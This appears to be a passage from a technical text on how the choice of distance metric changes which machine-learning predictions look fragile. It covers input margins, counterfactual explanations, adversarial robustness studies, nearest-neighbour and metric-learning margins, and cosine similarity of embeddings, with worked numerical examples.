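Changing how distance is measured can reverse which of two predictions looks more fragile, even when the decision boundary has only two flat pieces. Suppose a classifier puts an input in the first class when x₁ > 0 and x₁ + x₂ > 0, and in the second class otherwise. The points A = (1, 10) and B = (10, −8.4) are both in the first class. Under Euclidean distance, A looks more fragile because it is 1 from the boundary, while B is about 1.13 away. If distance is instead the largest change in either coordinate, B looks more fragile, at 0.8 from the boundary compared with 1 for A.

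| Point | Norm | Distance to x₁ = 0 | Distance to x₁ + x₂ = 0 | Input margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | l2 | 1 | 11/√2 = 7.78 | 1.00 |
| A | l-infinity | 1 | 11/2 = 5.50 | 1.00 |
| B | l2 | 10 | 1.6/√2 = 1.13 | 1.13 |
| B | l-infinity | 10 | 1.6/2 = 0.80 | 0.80 |

A is closer to the boundary in l2, and B is closer in l-infinity.

The piece of the boundary nearest A depends only on x₁, so changing x₂ as well would not help reach it. The piece nearest B depends on both features. Lowering each by 0.8 reduces their sum by 1.6 and reaches the boundary. This change has size 0.80 in l-infinity, which counts only the largest change to a feature, but 1.13 in l2, which counts both changes.

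If a flat piece of the decision boundary gives equal weight to k features and none to the others, an input's l2 distance to it is √k times the l-infinity distance, and the l1 distance is k times the l-infinity distance. Compared with the other two norms, l-infinity therefore makes predictions look more fragile when many small simultaneous changes would overturn them, and l1 makes predictions look more fragile when they depend on a single feature.

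Switching from l2 to l-infinity distance can reverse the order of two inputs' margins only if their l2 margins differ by a factor of at most √d, where d is the number of features. This holds for a boundary of any shape, because the l2 size of a change is at least its l-infinity size and at most √d times that. With two features, √d is about 1.41, and the l2 margins of A and B differ by a factor of only 1.13, so their order can reverse. For a CIFAR-10 image, which has 3,072 colour values, √d is about 55, so the limit rules out a reversal for very few pairs.

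### Dollars and logarithms

The order of two predictions by distance can also reverse at a single threshold if the size of a change depends on where it starts. Suppose a bank's classifier approves loans for applicants with incomes above $30,000, so it refuses an applicant who earns $20,000 and approves one who earns $42,000.

In dollars, the refused applicant is closer to the threshold, at a distance of 10,000 compared with 12,000 for the approved applicant. Switching to natural logarithms leaves both decisions unchanged but makes the approved applicant closer, at ln(42,000/30,000) = 0.34 compared with ln(30,000/20,000) = 0.41.

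Which order is right depends on the kind of error in the recorded incomes. If they may be wrong by up to $11,000, the refused applicant might really earn $31,000 and deserve approval, while the approved applicant earns at least $31,000, so that approval stands. If they may instead be wrong by a factor of up to 1.45, the refused applicant earns at most $29,000, so the refusal stands, but the approved applicant might earn only about $28,970, in which case the approval was a mistake.

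With one feature and one threshold, changing the scale can change which of two applicants is closer to the threshold only if they are on opposite sides of it. On any scale that keeps incomes in order, such as dollars or logarithms, an applicant with $25,000 is closer to a $30,000 threshold than one with $20,000, because $25,000 lies between $20,000 and $30,000.

The same problem arises when the distance is between a network's outputs instead of its inputs. Boman (2026) works out the distance to the decision boundary for both Euclidean and cosine distance in *Benchmarking non-conformity score functions in conformal prediction*. Euclidean distance orders predictions by the difference between the two highest probabilities. Cosine distance compares the directions of two vectors and ignores their lengths. Boman's formula for it amounts to dividing the same difference by the length of the probability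 vector before ordering the predictions.

| Probabilities | Difference | Euclidean distance | Cosine distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.55, 0.44, 0.01) | 0.11 | 0.078 | 0.0061 |
| (0.40, 0.30, 0.30) | 0.10 | 0.071 | 0.0074 |

The second prediction is closer to a tie in Euclidean distance, and the first is closer in cosine distance.

### Is any distance the right one?

These reversals support an argument that no distance is privileged:

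1. A classifier assigns a class to every input. This fixes the boundary but does not fix any distances.
2. Saying how close an input is to the boundary requires a distance.
3. Two distances can rank the same inputs differently.
4. Nothing in the classifier makes one distance more correct than another.

It follows that the classifier alone does not determine which of its predictions are most fragile.

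The first three premises are hard to dispute. Someone might reject the fourth because the scale of a classifier's training inputs could seem like its natural one. That scale helped determine the boundary during training, but the bank could store incomes as logarithms, convert the threshold to match, and make exactly the same decisions.

This conclusion concerns only the classifier. Which changes should count as small can still depend on facts about the world, such as the noise people expect, the limits on an adversary, and the effort or money a change requires.

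When the concern is noise, a suitable distance accounts for how noisy each feature is. Suppose the two features in the earlier example are sensor readings with independent Gaussian errors, each with a standard deviation of 0.5. The errors would flip the prediction for A about 2.3% of the time and for B about 1.2% of the time, so A is more fragile, as it is in l2. If the second sensor's standard deviation is 1 instead, B flips about 7.6% of the time and A still flips 2.3% of the time. A distance that divides the change in each reading by that sensor's standard deviation and then takes the l2 length puts B closer to the boundary, at 1.43, than A, at 2.0.

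If an adversary can tamper with both sensors but can't move either reading by more than 0.9 without setting off an alarm, they can flip B but not A. The relevant distance is then l-infinity, even if l2 still suits ordinary sensor errors better.

If people can change their own features by spending money or effort, a distance can measure how much they would have to spend. This is usually the hardest of the three to establish, because the amount varies from person to person.

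This reply works when we know which changes matter. But fragility then depends on what the classifier is used for, and one classifier can have several uses. A factory that must guard against both sensor errors and tampering has good reason to rank the same parts differently for each.

### Comparing income with years of work

Counterfactual explanations depend on how the size of a change is measured. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (2017) describes an ideal explanation as one that alters the input values as little as possible. Finding the smallest change for a loan applicant requires a way to compare dollars of income with years of employment.

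Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan (2019), in *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons*, report that researchers have mostly settled on the l1 norm, with each feature divided by its median absolute deviation. A feature's median absolute deviation is the median distance of its training values from their median. If incomes vary widely in the training data, a given number of dollars counts as a smaller change.

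Barocas and colleagues call scaling features by the data "somewhat arbitrary" from the applicant's point of view. One lender's data might make $5,000 of income equivalent to a year of work, and a competitor's might make it $10,000. Suppose both lenders use the same linear model, and an applicant would qualify with either $14,000 more income or two more years of employment. The first lender counts $14,000 as 2.8 years, so it recommends working two more years. The second counts it as 1.4 years, so it recommends earning more.

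With a linear model, the scale changes the advice but not the order of the applicants. If the model has two separate requirements, the order can change too. Suppose Ana falls short only on income, by $7,000, and Ben falls short only on work history, by one year. Under the first lender's scale, $7,000 counts as 1.4 years, so Ben is closer to approval. Under the second lender's scale, it counts as 0.7 years, so Ana is closer.

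Barocas and colleagues suggest measuring a change by how much money, effort or time it would take the applicant. This has a clearer meaning than a scale taken from the training data, but the distance then varies between applicants. A new job may be easy for one applicant to find and impossible for another, and the lender usually can't tell which. Many actions also change several features at once. Waiting for a raise increases both income and length of employment, while moving to a better-paid job increases income and resets length of employment. The easiest action may therefore correspond to a large distance in the data.

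The choice of distance also depends on what the explanation is for. Someone who wants to qualify next time needs to know the easiest change to make. But that explanation could hide the importance of features people can't change, which someone who suspects discrimination may need to know about. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* recommends giving people several explanations in many cases, based on different nearby inputs, rather than only the closest one under a preferred distance.

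### Long changes that flip little

Image data has no similar conflict of units, since every feature is a pixel value. Yet the l2 distance between two images can still be a poor guide to whether a classifier treats them differently. For their six mild alterations, Kalita and Singh measured the average l2 distance between the original and altered images at the network's input, and the share of predictions that flipped in the frozen convolutional networks:

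| Alteration | CIFAR-10: distance | CIFAR-10: flips | Retinal scans: distance | Retinal scans: flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness | 19.1 | 2.8% | 8.3 | 3.7% |
| Rotation | 15.2 | 9.8% | 0.0 | 0.0% |
| JPEG compression | 9.3 | 21.7% | 0.6 | 2.3% |
| Contrast | 7.6 | 2.5% | 5.4 | 3.6% |
| Blur | 5.5 | 9.1% | 6.1 | 14.9% |
| Noise | 2.6 | 6.1% | 2.6 | 21.9% |

On CIFAR-10, JPEG compression moved the images about half as far as the change in brightness but flipped nearly eight times as many predictions. Among the 15 possible pairs of the six alterations, the alteration that moved the images further flipped more predictions in only 8, about what chance would give. Noise moved the images equally far on both datasets but flipped over three times as many predictions on the retinal scans. The rotation of 2 degrees left the retinal scans unchanged because they are only 28 pixels wide and the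 program rounds to the nearest pixel.

These averages over many images compare kinds of alteration and don't show which individual predictions change rank. They are also consistent with the guarantee that no change shorter than a prediction's l2 margin can alter it. But most predictions survived even the longest of these changes, so its length is a poor guide to its effect. Someone who expects compressed images would do better to measure how much compression each prediction survives, which is another distance and gives its own ranking.

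The choice of alterations also affects which networks look stable. When Kalita and Singh ranked networks by their average consistency score, rankings based on one alteration had an average rank correlation of 0.44 with the ranking based on all six, compared with 0.88 for rankings based on five.

### Margins in chosen directions

Networks respond strongly to input changes in some directions and barely at all to changes in others. *Hold me tight! Influence of discriminative features on deep network boundaries* (Ortiz-Jiménez, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues, 2020) measured this by restricting DeepFool to one set of directions at a time. The restricted margin is the l2 length of the smallest change within those directions that alters the predicted class. It can't be smaller than the ordinary input margin, because the search covers fewer possible changes.

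The first experiment used 100-dimensional data in which one direction determined the class and the other 99 contained only noise. The network classified all the test examples correctly. Its median margin was 2.50 along the direction that determined the class and 12.36 when the search for the boundary could use only the noise directions.

A search limited to three random directions gave a median margin of 27.90, larger than either of the other two. Random directions mostly miss the one in which the boundary is closest, so someone who tests only a few could conclude that the boundary is far away when it is close.

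Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues measured image classifiers' margins separately for changes of different frequencies. Low-frequency changes are broad shifts in light and dark, and high-frequency changes are fine patterns that vary from pixel to pixel. On MNIST and ImageNet, margins were small for low frequencies and large for high ones. On CIFAR-10, they were more even across frequencies.

The pattern came largely from the data. When the researchers swapped the low and high frequencies in the MNIST and ImageNet images and trained networks on the results, the margins largely followed the swap, though not exactly. Removing high frequencies from the CIFAR-10 training images produced a network with large margins in those frequencies. So a prediction may be far from the boundary for fine noise but close to it for a change in shading. The study reports how the margins are distributed over many images,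 so it doesn't show how often the order of two images by margin reverses from one frequency to another.

In *Input margins can predict generalization too*, Mouton, Theunissen and Davel (2023) tested whether restricted margins are better at predicting how accurate a network will be on new images. They used a public collection of 550 networks divided into eight tasks. All the networks fit their training data almost perfectly, but their test accuracy varied. For each network, they averaged the margins of up to 5,000 correctly classified training images. They then compared the networks' ranking by average margin with their ranking by test accuracy.

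Mouton and colleagues searched for the boundary with a version of DeepFool restricted to the directions in which the training images vary most. Principal component analysis finds these directions in order of variance, and the researchers used the first three to eight, depending on the dataset.

| Distance that the average uses | Average rank correlation with test accuracy |
|---|---|
| Restricted input margin | 0.66 |
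| Feature-space distance, first hidden layer | 0.51 |
| Feature-space distance, average over hidden layers | 0.42 |
| Unrestricted input margin | 0.24 |

The unrestricted margin was a poor predictor, and for two tasks its correlation was slightly negative. On a dataset of flower photographs, the correlation was −0.14 with the unrestricted margin and 0.80 with the restricted one. But the restricted margin did worse on one of the two tasks that used the CINIC-10 dataset, with a correlation of 0.23 compared with 0.36 for the unrestricted margin.

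The researchers also took several steps to find the restricted margin but only one to estimate the unrestricted margin. They chose the one-step estimate because it predicted accuracy better than the longer search, so this difference probably doesn't explain the gap. Their explanation is supported by a further test on two tasks, where adding more directions gradually lowered the correlation until it matched that of the unrestricted margin.

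Mouton and colleagues illustrate the idea with the border pixels of MNIST digits, which are black in every training image. The shortest path to the boundary may change these pixels, but they will be black in new digits too. Mouton and colleagues note that restricting the search is equivalent to defining a new distance, and that it is still an open question what conditions such a distance should satisfy.

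Their result concerns the average margin of a network, so it doesn't show that restricted margins are better at flagging individual predictions. Restricted margins would be worse for some purposes, such as measuring robustness to attacks, because an attacker can change the border pixels and a restricted margin wouldn't account for that change.

### Small changes that alter the true class

Under the distances discussed so far, every change of prediction counts as a sign of fragility, even when the prediction should change because someone has edited a 3 until it looks like a 5. *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020) studies small edits that change what people see but not the classifier's prediction.

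They tested this on MNIST with l-infinity changes of up to 0.4, on a pixel scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white). A program altered 100 digits, and one of the researchers altered another 50 by hand. An edit counted as successful if at least 70% of the people who labelled the result agreed on a new digit. 37% of the automatic edits and 88% of the manual ones succeeded.

One classifier provably kept the correct original label for at least 87% of the test images under any change of this size. On the automatically edited digits, its predictions matched the original labels 96% of the time but matched the digit people saw after the edits only 63% of the time. On the manually edited digits, they matched what people saw only 12% of the time. The proof was correct and the predictions had large margins, but they should have changed wherever the edits made people see a different digit.

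Other robust classifiers had the same problem. When the automatic edits changed what people saw, an ordinary network agreed with people 51% of the time, compared with 8% for a robust model called Binary-ABS. Tramèr and colleagues also trained networks to resist changes of different sizes, and those trained against larger changes agreed with people less often.

A smaller limit on the change only partly solves the problem, because two changes of the same size can affect an image differently. In one ImageNet example, an edit with an l2 size of 19 replaces a goldfinch with a pineapple, while random noise of the same size is imperceptible. A classifier that keeps its prediction for every change of this size will still predict goldfinch when the image shows a pineapple, but one that is robust only to smaller changes may change its prediction because of the noise.

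A distance would avoid this conflict if every input were closer to all inputs of its own class than to any input of another class. Tramèr and colleagues prove that building such a distance is as hard as building a perfect classifier. With the distance and one labelled example of each class, anyone could classify a new input correctly by giving it the label of the nearest example. So we generally can't expect to find a perfect distance first and then use it to check a classifier.

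An imperfect distance can still be useful. Tramèr and colleagues chose MNIST because it was the only image task where researchers had achieved strong robustness to changes this large. Most of the limits in earlier sections are far smaller, and an edit within 8/255 is much less likely to change what an image shows. As the limit grows, a large margin becomes weaker evidence that the model is predicting as it should.

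### Distances that follow perception

Researchers have also tried to build distances that agree better with human vision. The perceptual distances LPIPS, DISTS and DreamSim compare a neural network's internal representations of two images, which makes them less sensitive to exact pixel values.

Perceptual distances such as LPIPS can rank the sizes of changes differently from the usual norms. *RAID* (2025) is a collection of adversarial images for testing programs that detect AI-generated pictures. With l-infinity limits of 8/255, 16/255 and 32/255, the average LPIPS distance from the original images was 0.09, 0.24 and 0.40, with standard deviations of 0.07, 0.13 and 0.16. The averages rise with the limit, but the values overlap, so a change that is smaller in l-infinity can be larger in LPIPS. For example, an image one standard deviation above the average at 8/255 has an LPIPS distance of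 0.16, while an image one standard deviation below the average at 16/255 has a distance of 0.11.

Changes of equal l1 size can also differ in perceptual distance. *How Much Do $\ell_1$ Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?* (2026) compared attacks that could change a few pixels a lot with attacks that capped the change to each pixel. On ImageNet photographs, the capped attacks remained highly effective and had lower LPIPS and DISTS distances at about the same l1 size. Both this study and *RAID* caution that a low perceptual distance doesn't prove that people would fail to notice the change.

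Perceptual distances can disagree with each other, so which predictions look fragile can depend on which one is used. *Learning a Maximum Entropy Model for Visual Textures using Diffusion* (2026) tested LPIPS, DISTS and DreamSim on textures. The distance between two pieces cut from the same texture should be smaller than the distance between a piece of the original and a computer-generated imitation. DreamSim followed this order most consistently over 10,000 pairs. That is a reason to prefer it for textures, but not necessarily for medical scans or handwriting.

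Another approach builds the distance from the classification task. *Disentangling Safe and Unsafe Corruptions via Anisotropy and Locality* (2025) proposes Projected Displacement, which measures how far a change goes in directions that the data suggest are unsafe for that input. It can distinguish safe from unsafe changes that have the same size in the usual norms. In one example, noise, motion blur and a change in colour saturation all have an l-infinity size of 240/255. In the paper's experiments, Projected Displacement was competitive with DreamSim at separating safe from unsafe changes.

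Since Projected Displacement depends on the input, it can reverse which of two inputs looks more fragile, even at a single flat boundary. It can also use information about the task, such as which classes are closely related. A change that turns one breed of dog into another could then count as less serious than one that turns a dog into a truck. People who disagree about which mistakes are serious would have reason to use different distances.

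Margins are also harder to measure with perceptual distances. Mouton and colleagues note that methods for finding points on the boundary mostly work with l1, l2, l-infinity and similar norms. One workaround is to use an ordinary attack to find several changes that flip the prediction, then keep the one with the smallest perceptual distance. This gives a valid upper bound on the perceptual margin, but the true margin may be much smaller because the attack does not minimize perceptual distance.

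### Measuring again with another distance

Even without one correct distance, it's possible to check how much the choice matters for a given set of predictions:

1. List the distances that have a good reason behind them, such as expected sensor errors or an attacker's limits.
2. Estimate each prediction's input margin under each distance.
3. Flag the same share of predictions each time, such as the 5% with the smallest margins. A single numerical cut-off wouldn't be comparable between distances.
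4. Compare the lists of flagged predictions.

With 1,000 predictions, each list would contain 50, and two unrelated rankings would share two or three of them on average. If the lists share 45, the choice of distance barely changes which predictions a person should review. If they share only 15, then 35 of the 50 predictions on each list are flagged under one distance but not the other.

Some of the difference between the l2 and l-infinity lists may come from attacks that failed to find the shortest change. Repeating the attack under the same distance, with different random starting points, gives a rough estimate of how much. If two l2 runs each flag 50 predictions and have only 30 in common, an overlap of 30 between l2 and l-infinity is no evidence that the choice of distance affects which predictions look fragile.

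When two distances flag the same predictions as fragile, their agreement is informative only if they could have disagreed. For a two-class linear classifier with unrestricted inputs, all norms rank predictions in the same order, so adding another norm tests nothing. Rescaling the inputs, for example by taking logarithms, is a better test. For images, agreement between l2 and l-infinity doesn't show that a perceptual or compression-based distance would flag the same cases.

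Predictions that appear on every list are the safest to treat as fragile. The others are still worth keeping, along with the distance that flagged them, because the distance indicates which kind of error to check for. The bank's refusal at $20,000 is closer to the decision boundary in dollars, so a reviewer should look for a missing payment of a fixed amount. The approval at $42,000 is closer in logarithms, so the reviewer should look for an error that grows with income, such as a wrong exchange rate.

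## Classifiers whose boundary is built from a distance

Some classifiers use a distance to make their predictions, so changing the distance function can move the decision boundary and change the predictions themselves. In the previous section, the boundary stayed fixed and a new distance function changed only which predictions looked fragile. A nearest-neighbour classifier stores labelled examples and gives each new input the class of the closest one. A prototype classifier does the same with a small set of representative points. A kernel classifier counts a vote from every stored example and gives closer examples more weight. Other systems compare embeddings, lists of numbers that a model has learned to represent words, pictures or products.

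### One query, two answers

Suppose a nearest-neighbour classifier has stored a positive example at (3, 3) and a negative one at (4, 0), and has to classify the point (0, 0).

| Distance | To the positive example | To the negative example | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| l2 | 4.24 | 4.00 | negative |
| l-infinity | 3.00 | 4.00 | positive |
| l1 | 6.00 | 4.00 | negative |
| l2, with the second feature halved | 3.35 | 4.00 | positive |

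The positive example differs from the query in both features. The l-infinity distance counts only one of these differences, and halving the second feature shrinks one of them. If we multiply the second feature by s, the positive example is closer in l2 when 9 + 9s² < 16, which means s < 0.882. Shrinking the feature by 12%, rather than by half, is therefore enough to flip the prediction.

If a feature's values are halved, a linear classifier can keep every prediction the same by doubling that feature's weight. A plain nearest-neighbour classifier has no weights to adjust, so halving a feature can change its predictions.

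Multiplying all distances by the same number never changes which example is nearest, but it can change a kernel classifier's prediction. Suppose there is a second positive example at (3, −3), and each example's vote is exp(−d²/(2h²)), where d is its l2 distance from the query and the bandwidth h controls how quickly votes shrink with distance. Doubling h has the same effect as halving every distance. With h = 1, the two positive votes add up to 0.74 times the negative vote, so the prediction is negative. With h = 2, they add up to 1.56 times the negative vote, so the prediction is positive.

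Zhang, Peng and Yang (2026), in *Nonparametric Classification under Adversarial Attacks*, show that a classifier should smooth more when it faces attacks. They study a related classifier that fits a separate polynomial in each small cell of the input space. Narrow cells let it pick up small patches of one class inside another, but an attack can then easily flip the prediction for any input within the attack radius r of a patch's edge. Wide cells erase the patches, which causes some mistakes even without an attack. When the class probabilities change at a limited rate, the cell width that balances these two sources of error in the worst case grows in proportion to √r. Quadrupling the attack radius therefore doubles this width, provided there is enough data for the attack radius to determine it.

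### Moving the query or moving the examples

With two stored examples and l2 distance, the boundary is the line of points equally far from both. Let a be the distance from the query to the nearer example, b the distance to the other one, and D the distance between the examples. Then

input margin = (b² − a²) / (2D) = (18 − 16) / (2√10) = 0.316

The shortest step to the boundary is (−0.1, 0.3), which ends 4.11 from both examples.

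Crammer, Gilad-Bachrach and colleagues (2002), in *Margin Analysis of the LVQ Algorithm*, contrast this with the hypothesis margin, which is how far the classifier can move before its prediction changes. For a classifier built on stored examples, this is how far all the examples can move, each in its own direction. In the worst case, the negative example moves straight away from the query and the positive one moves straight towards it. If each moves by t, the gap between the two distances shrinks by 2t, so

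hypothesis margin = (b − a) / 2 = (4.243 − 4) / 2 = 0.121

With many stored examples, a is the distance to the nearest example and b is the distance to the nearest example of a different class. Crammer and colleagues define the margin relative to the true class, so their margin is negative when the prediction is wrong.

The hypothesis margin is never larger than the input margin. Suppose the query moves by a distance t. By the triangle inequality, the example that was nearest is now at most a + t away, and every example of another class is at least b − t away. The prediction therefore can't change while a + t < b − t, that is, while t is less than the hypothesis margin, (b − a)/2. This makes the hypothesis margin a certified radius that takes only two distances to compute. The proof holds for any distance that satisfies the triangle inequality, as long as the same distance is used to find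 the neighbours and to measure the move.

The two margins can rank queries differently. The point (3.6, 1.2) lies on the line segment between the two examples, 1.26 from the negative one and 1.90 from the positive one. Its input margin and hypothesis margin are both 0.316, while (0, 0) has the same input margin but a smaller hypothesis margin. If every stored example might be off by up to 0.2, the prediction at (0, 0) could flip but the one at (3.6, 1.2) could not. A small shift in the examples tilts the boundary, which moves it more at points far from them.

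The input margin is the right measure for possible errors in the new input, and the hypothesis margin for possible errors in the stored examples. The two margins are equal for the unit-length linear classifiers in the section on active learning. Neither accounts for the addition of a stored example. For instance, adding a positive example at (1, 1) would flip the prediction at (0, 0).

Crammer and colleagues prefer the hypothesis margin for training prototypes because the input margin is harder to compute and can change greatly when a prototype moves slightly. They also show that an older method, learning vector quantization, approximately maximises the hypothesis margin. This method moves prototypes towards examples of their own class and away from examples of other classes.

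### Distances learned for accuracy

Metric learning uses labelled data to choose a distance, usually to make a nearest-neighbour classifier more accurate. A common method multiplies the inputs by a matrix and then takes the l2 distance, which gives a Mahalanobis distance. The matrix stretches the directions that help separate the classes and shrinks the others.

Metric learning can bring the boundary much closer to the examples. Suppose two examples of different classes are at (0, 0) and (0.2, 2). With plain l2 distance, the boundary is halfway between them, about 1 from each. If the second feature is noisy, metric learning may give all the weight to the first. The boundary is then the line x₁ = 0.1, and an l2 change of just over 0.1 is enough to flip either example.

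Wang, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Provably Robust Metric Learning*, tested whether this happens on six datasets. They compared Euclidean distance with distances learned by several methods, including their own, ARML, and two established ones, NCA and LMNN, which aim for neighbours of the same class. They measured changes to the input in l2, whichever distance the classifier used. The table shows the share of test inputs that each classifier either misclassified or could be made to misclassify by a change within the given radius.

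| Dataset | Radius | Euclidean | NCA | LMNN | ARML |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0 | 3.3% | 2.5% | 3.2% | 2.4% |
| MNIST | 0.5 | 11.2% | 14.0% | 64.1% | 8.9% |
| MNIST | 1.0 | 27.4% | 45.2% | 99.9% | 22.2% |
| Pendigits | 0 | 3.2% | 3.4% | 2.9% | 2.8% |
| Pendigits | 0.2 | 34.7% | 58.6% | 57.0% | 34.4% |
| Splice | 0 | 32.0% | 13.0% | 19.0% | 13.0% |
| Splice | 0.2 | 67.7% | 40.4% | 53.3% | 37.0% |

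On five of the six datasets, NCA and LMNN were less robust than Euclidean distance at every radius above zero, although they were usually more accurate on unaltered inputs. The exception was Splice, where Euclidean distance misclassified almost a third of the unaltered inputs.

These figures are exact, which is rarely possible for deep networks. For each stored example of another class, a solver can find the shortest move that brings the query closer to that example than to any example of the query's own class. The shortest of these moves is the input margin. When 11 neighbours voted, Wang and colleagues could compute only upper and lower bounds. On MNIST at radius 1.0, the error was between 10.4% and 36.0% for Euclidean distance and between 12.0% and 52.8% for NCA. The ranges overlap, so they don't establish which was more robust.

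ARML adjusts the matrix to increase a lower bound on the l2 margins of the training examples. It was at least as robust as every other distance at every radius above zero, without losing accuracy overall, although its advantage over Euclidean distance was often small. Both the training and the tests used l2 changes, so the results don't show that ARML would resist other kinds of change. *Towards Certified Robustness of Distance Metric Learning* (2020) also reports larger margins without a loss of accuracy, so learned distances need not be fragile.

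### How far apart the classes are

If every stored example is at least 2r from every example of another class, a nearest-neighbour classifier is robust to perturbations smaller than r around each stored example. A point less than r from one example is more than r from every example of a different class, so its nearest neighbour has the same class as that example.

Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, measured these separations in l-infinity for four image datasets, with pixel values from 0 to 1:

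| Dataset | Closest training images of different classes | Half that distance | Closest test and training images of different classes | Usual attack limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.180 | 0.090 | 0.224 | 0.005 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 0.094 | 0.047 | 0.110 | 0.031 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.212 | 0.106 | 0.220 | 0.031 |
| MNIST | 0.737 | 0.369 | 0.812 | 0.1 |

The figures exclude a few duplicate or very noisy images. Half the separation is larger than the usual attack limit on every dataset, and more than three times that limit on CIFAR-10.

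Yang and colleagues prove that if whole classes are at least 2r apart, assigning each input to the nearest class is perfectly accurate and robust up to r. They conclude that accuracy and robustness need not conflict on datasets with this separation. They attribute the lower accuracy of robust networks to the training methods, partly because the networks do much worse on test images than on training images.

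The theorem doesn't show how to learn such a classifier, because it uses the distance to the whole class, including images nobody has collected. A CIFAR-10 test image is at least 0.22 from every training image of another class, but the nearest training image of its own class may be even further away. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) likewise says that the difficulty is in learning robust classifiers that work on new data, and emphasises the amount of training data.

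The separation is also less impressive because it is measured in l-infinity. Two CIFAR-10 images are 0.212 apart if just one of their 3,072 colour values differs by 54 steps out of 255. And people can make new images that fall in the gap between a dataset's images. Half the MNIST separation is 0.37, and Tramèr and colleagues changed the digit that people saw with edits of up to 0.4.

### Cosine and Euclidean distance

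Systems that compare embeddings often use cosine similarity, the dot product of two vectors divided by the product of their lengths. It is 1 if they point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. Cosine distance is 1 minus this similarity. If x and y both have length 1, expanding the square gives

‖x − y‖² = 1 + 1 − 2(x·y) = 2 × cosine distance

On unit-length vectors, Euclidean and cosine distance rank neighbours in the same order, so they give the same nearest-neighbour predictions. They can disagree when the vectors have different lengths. For the query (1, 0), the point (1, 0.5) is closer than (5, 0) in Euclidean distance (0.5 compared with 4), but (5, 0) is closer in cosine distance because it points in the same direction as the query.

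Even on unit-length vectors, where the predictions agree, the two distances can disagree about which prediction is more fragile. The table shows the distances from two queries to the nearest example and to the nearest one of another class:

| Query | Euclidean distances | Half the gap | Cosine distances | Half the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.2 and 0.4 | 0.10 | 0.02 and 0.08 | 0.03 |
| Second | 1.0 and 1.1 | 0.05 | 0.50 and 0.605 | 0.05 |

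The second query looks more fragile in Euclidean distance, and the first looks more fragile in cosine distance. The order reverses only when fragility is measured by the gap between two distances. If the queries can move only among unit-length vectors, their input margins rank them the same way with either distance, because the nearest boundary point is the same under both.

Half the gap in cosine distance isn't a certified radius either, because cosine distance doesn't satisfy the triangle inequality. Suppose the query coincides with one example and is at right angles to an example of the other class. Half the gap is 0.5, but the boundary is at 45 degrees, a cosine distance of 0.29. Using the angle itself as the distance avoids this problem.

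### Same predictions, different neighbours

Cosine similarities between embeddings can also be arbitrary, as Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus (2024), in *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?*, show for recommender systems. These systems often predict how much a user will like an item by taking the dot product of two embeddings. Suppose a user has the embedding (2, 1), and items A, B and C have embeddings (1, 1), (1, −1) and (−1, 1). The predicted scores are 3, 1 and −1. If we multiply the first coordinate of every item by 3 and divide the user's by 3, the scores stay the same but the similarities change:

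| First coordinate of the items | Similarity of A and B | Similarity of A and C |
|---|---|---|
| Multiplied by 3 | 0.8 | −0.8 |
| Unchanged | 0 | 0 |
| Divided by 3 | −0.8 | 0.8 |

A nearest-neighbour classifier would give A the label of B in the first case and the label of C in the last, although all three versions make the same recommendations.

Steck and colleagues prove that linear models have this freedom under one common training penalty, which depends only on the product of the user and item embeddings. In an extreme case, one choice of scale makes every item completely dissimilar to every other. Penalizing the user and item embeddings separately gives a single set of similarities, but Steck and colleagues leave open whether this set is the best measure of similarity. Their suggestions include training with cosine similarity from the start, or computing cosine similarity in the original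 data space.

Bouhsine (2026) replies in *In Defense of Cosine Similarity* that the training is at fault, not cosine similarity. If training keeps every item embedding at length 1, a coordinate cannot be stretched, because that would change the lengths. Normalising the embeddings after training does not fix this, because (3, 1) and (3, −1) still have a cosine similarity of 0.8.

Bouhsine's proof that the rule excludes every stretch has a gap, because stretching one coordinate can cancel shrinking another. Scaled to length 1, items A and B are (0.707, 0.707) and (0.707, −0.707). Multiplying the first coordinate by 1.225 and the second by 0.707 gives (0.866, 0.5) and (0.866, −0.5). Both still have length 1, but their similarity rises from 0 to 0.5. A large collection of items pointing in many directions would normally rule this out, so the advice to normalise during training is still reasonable.

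The same freedom exists inside neural networks. In *Gauge Freedom and Metric Dependence in Neural Representation Spaces*, Cain (2026) stretched the last internal representation of a small CIFAR-10 network and adjusted the final layer so that the predictions stayed the same. When the most stretched direction grew 20 times as much as the least stretched one, the nearest neighbour by cosine similarity changed for about 37% of images. Such a stretch can also change the feature-space margin, because the final layer's weights change, but it doesn't change the logit margin.

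Cain suggests whitening, which rescales the representation so that it varies equally in every direction. This would standardize the distance, but not necessarily make it a good one. In a network that Cain trained on handwritten digits, whitening would stretch the least variable direction about 49 times as much as the most variable one. If that direction contains mostly noise, whitening amplifies the noise. For text, *Anisotropy Decides Cosine vs. Rank Metrics for Text Embeddings* (2026) proposes a way to check whether a given model's geometry makes cosine similarity reliable.

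### The charge of circularity

When the same distance defines the boundary and measures the margin, a bad choice of distance affects both, so a large margin would not be evidence that the distance was a good one.

Gilad-Bachrach, Navot and Tishby (2004), in *Margin Based Feature Selection*, point out that a nearest-neighbour classifier has the largest possible margin on its training data, measured by the distance it uses to classify. Suppose the two closest training examples of different classes are 2r apart. Any boundary that separates them must come within r of at least one. The nearest-neighbour boundary never comes closer than r to any training example, so no other boundary can have a larger margin.

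A nearest-neighbor classifier makes its smallest margin as large as possible under any distance, including a useless one. Suppose a hospital gives each new patient the diagnosis of the stored patient with the closest record number. The boundaries lie halfway between record numbers, which maximizes the smallest margin, but the diagnoses are worthless.

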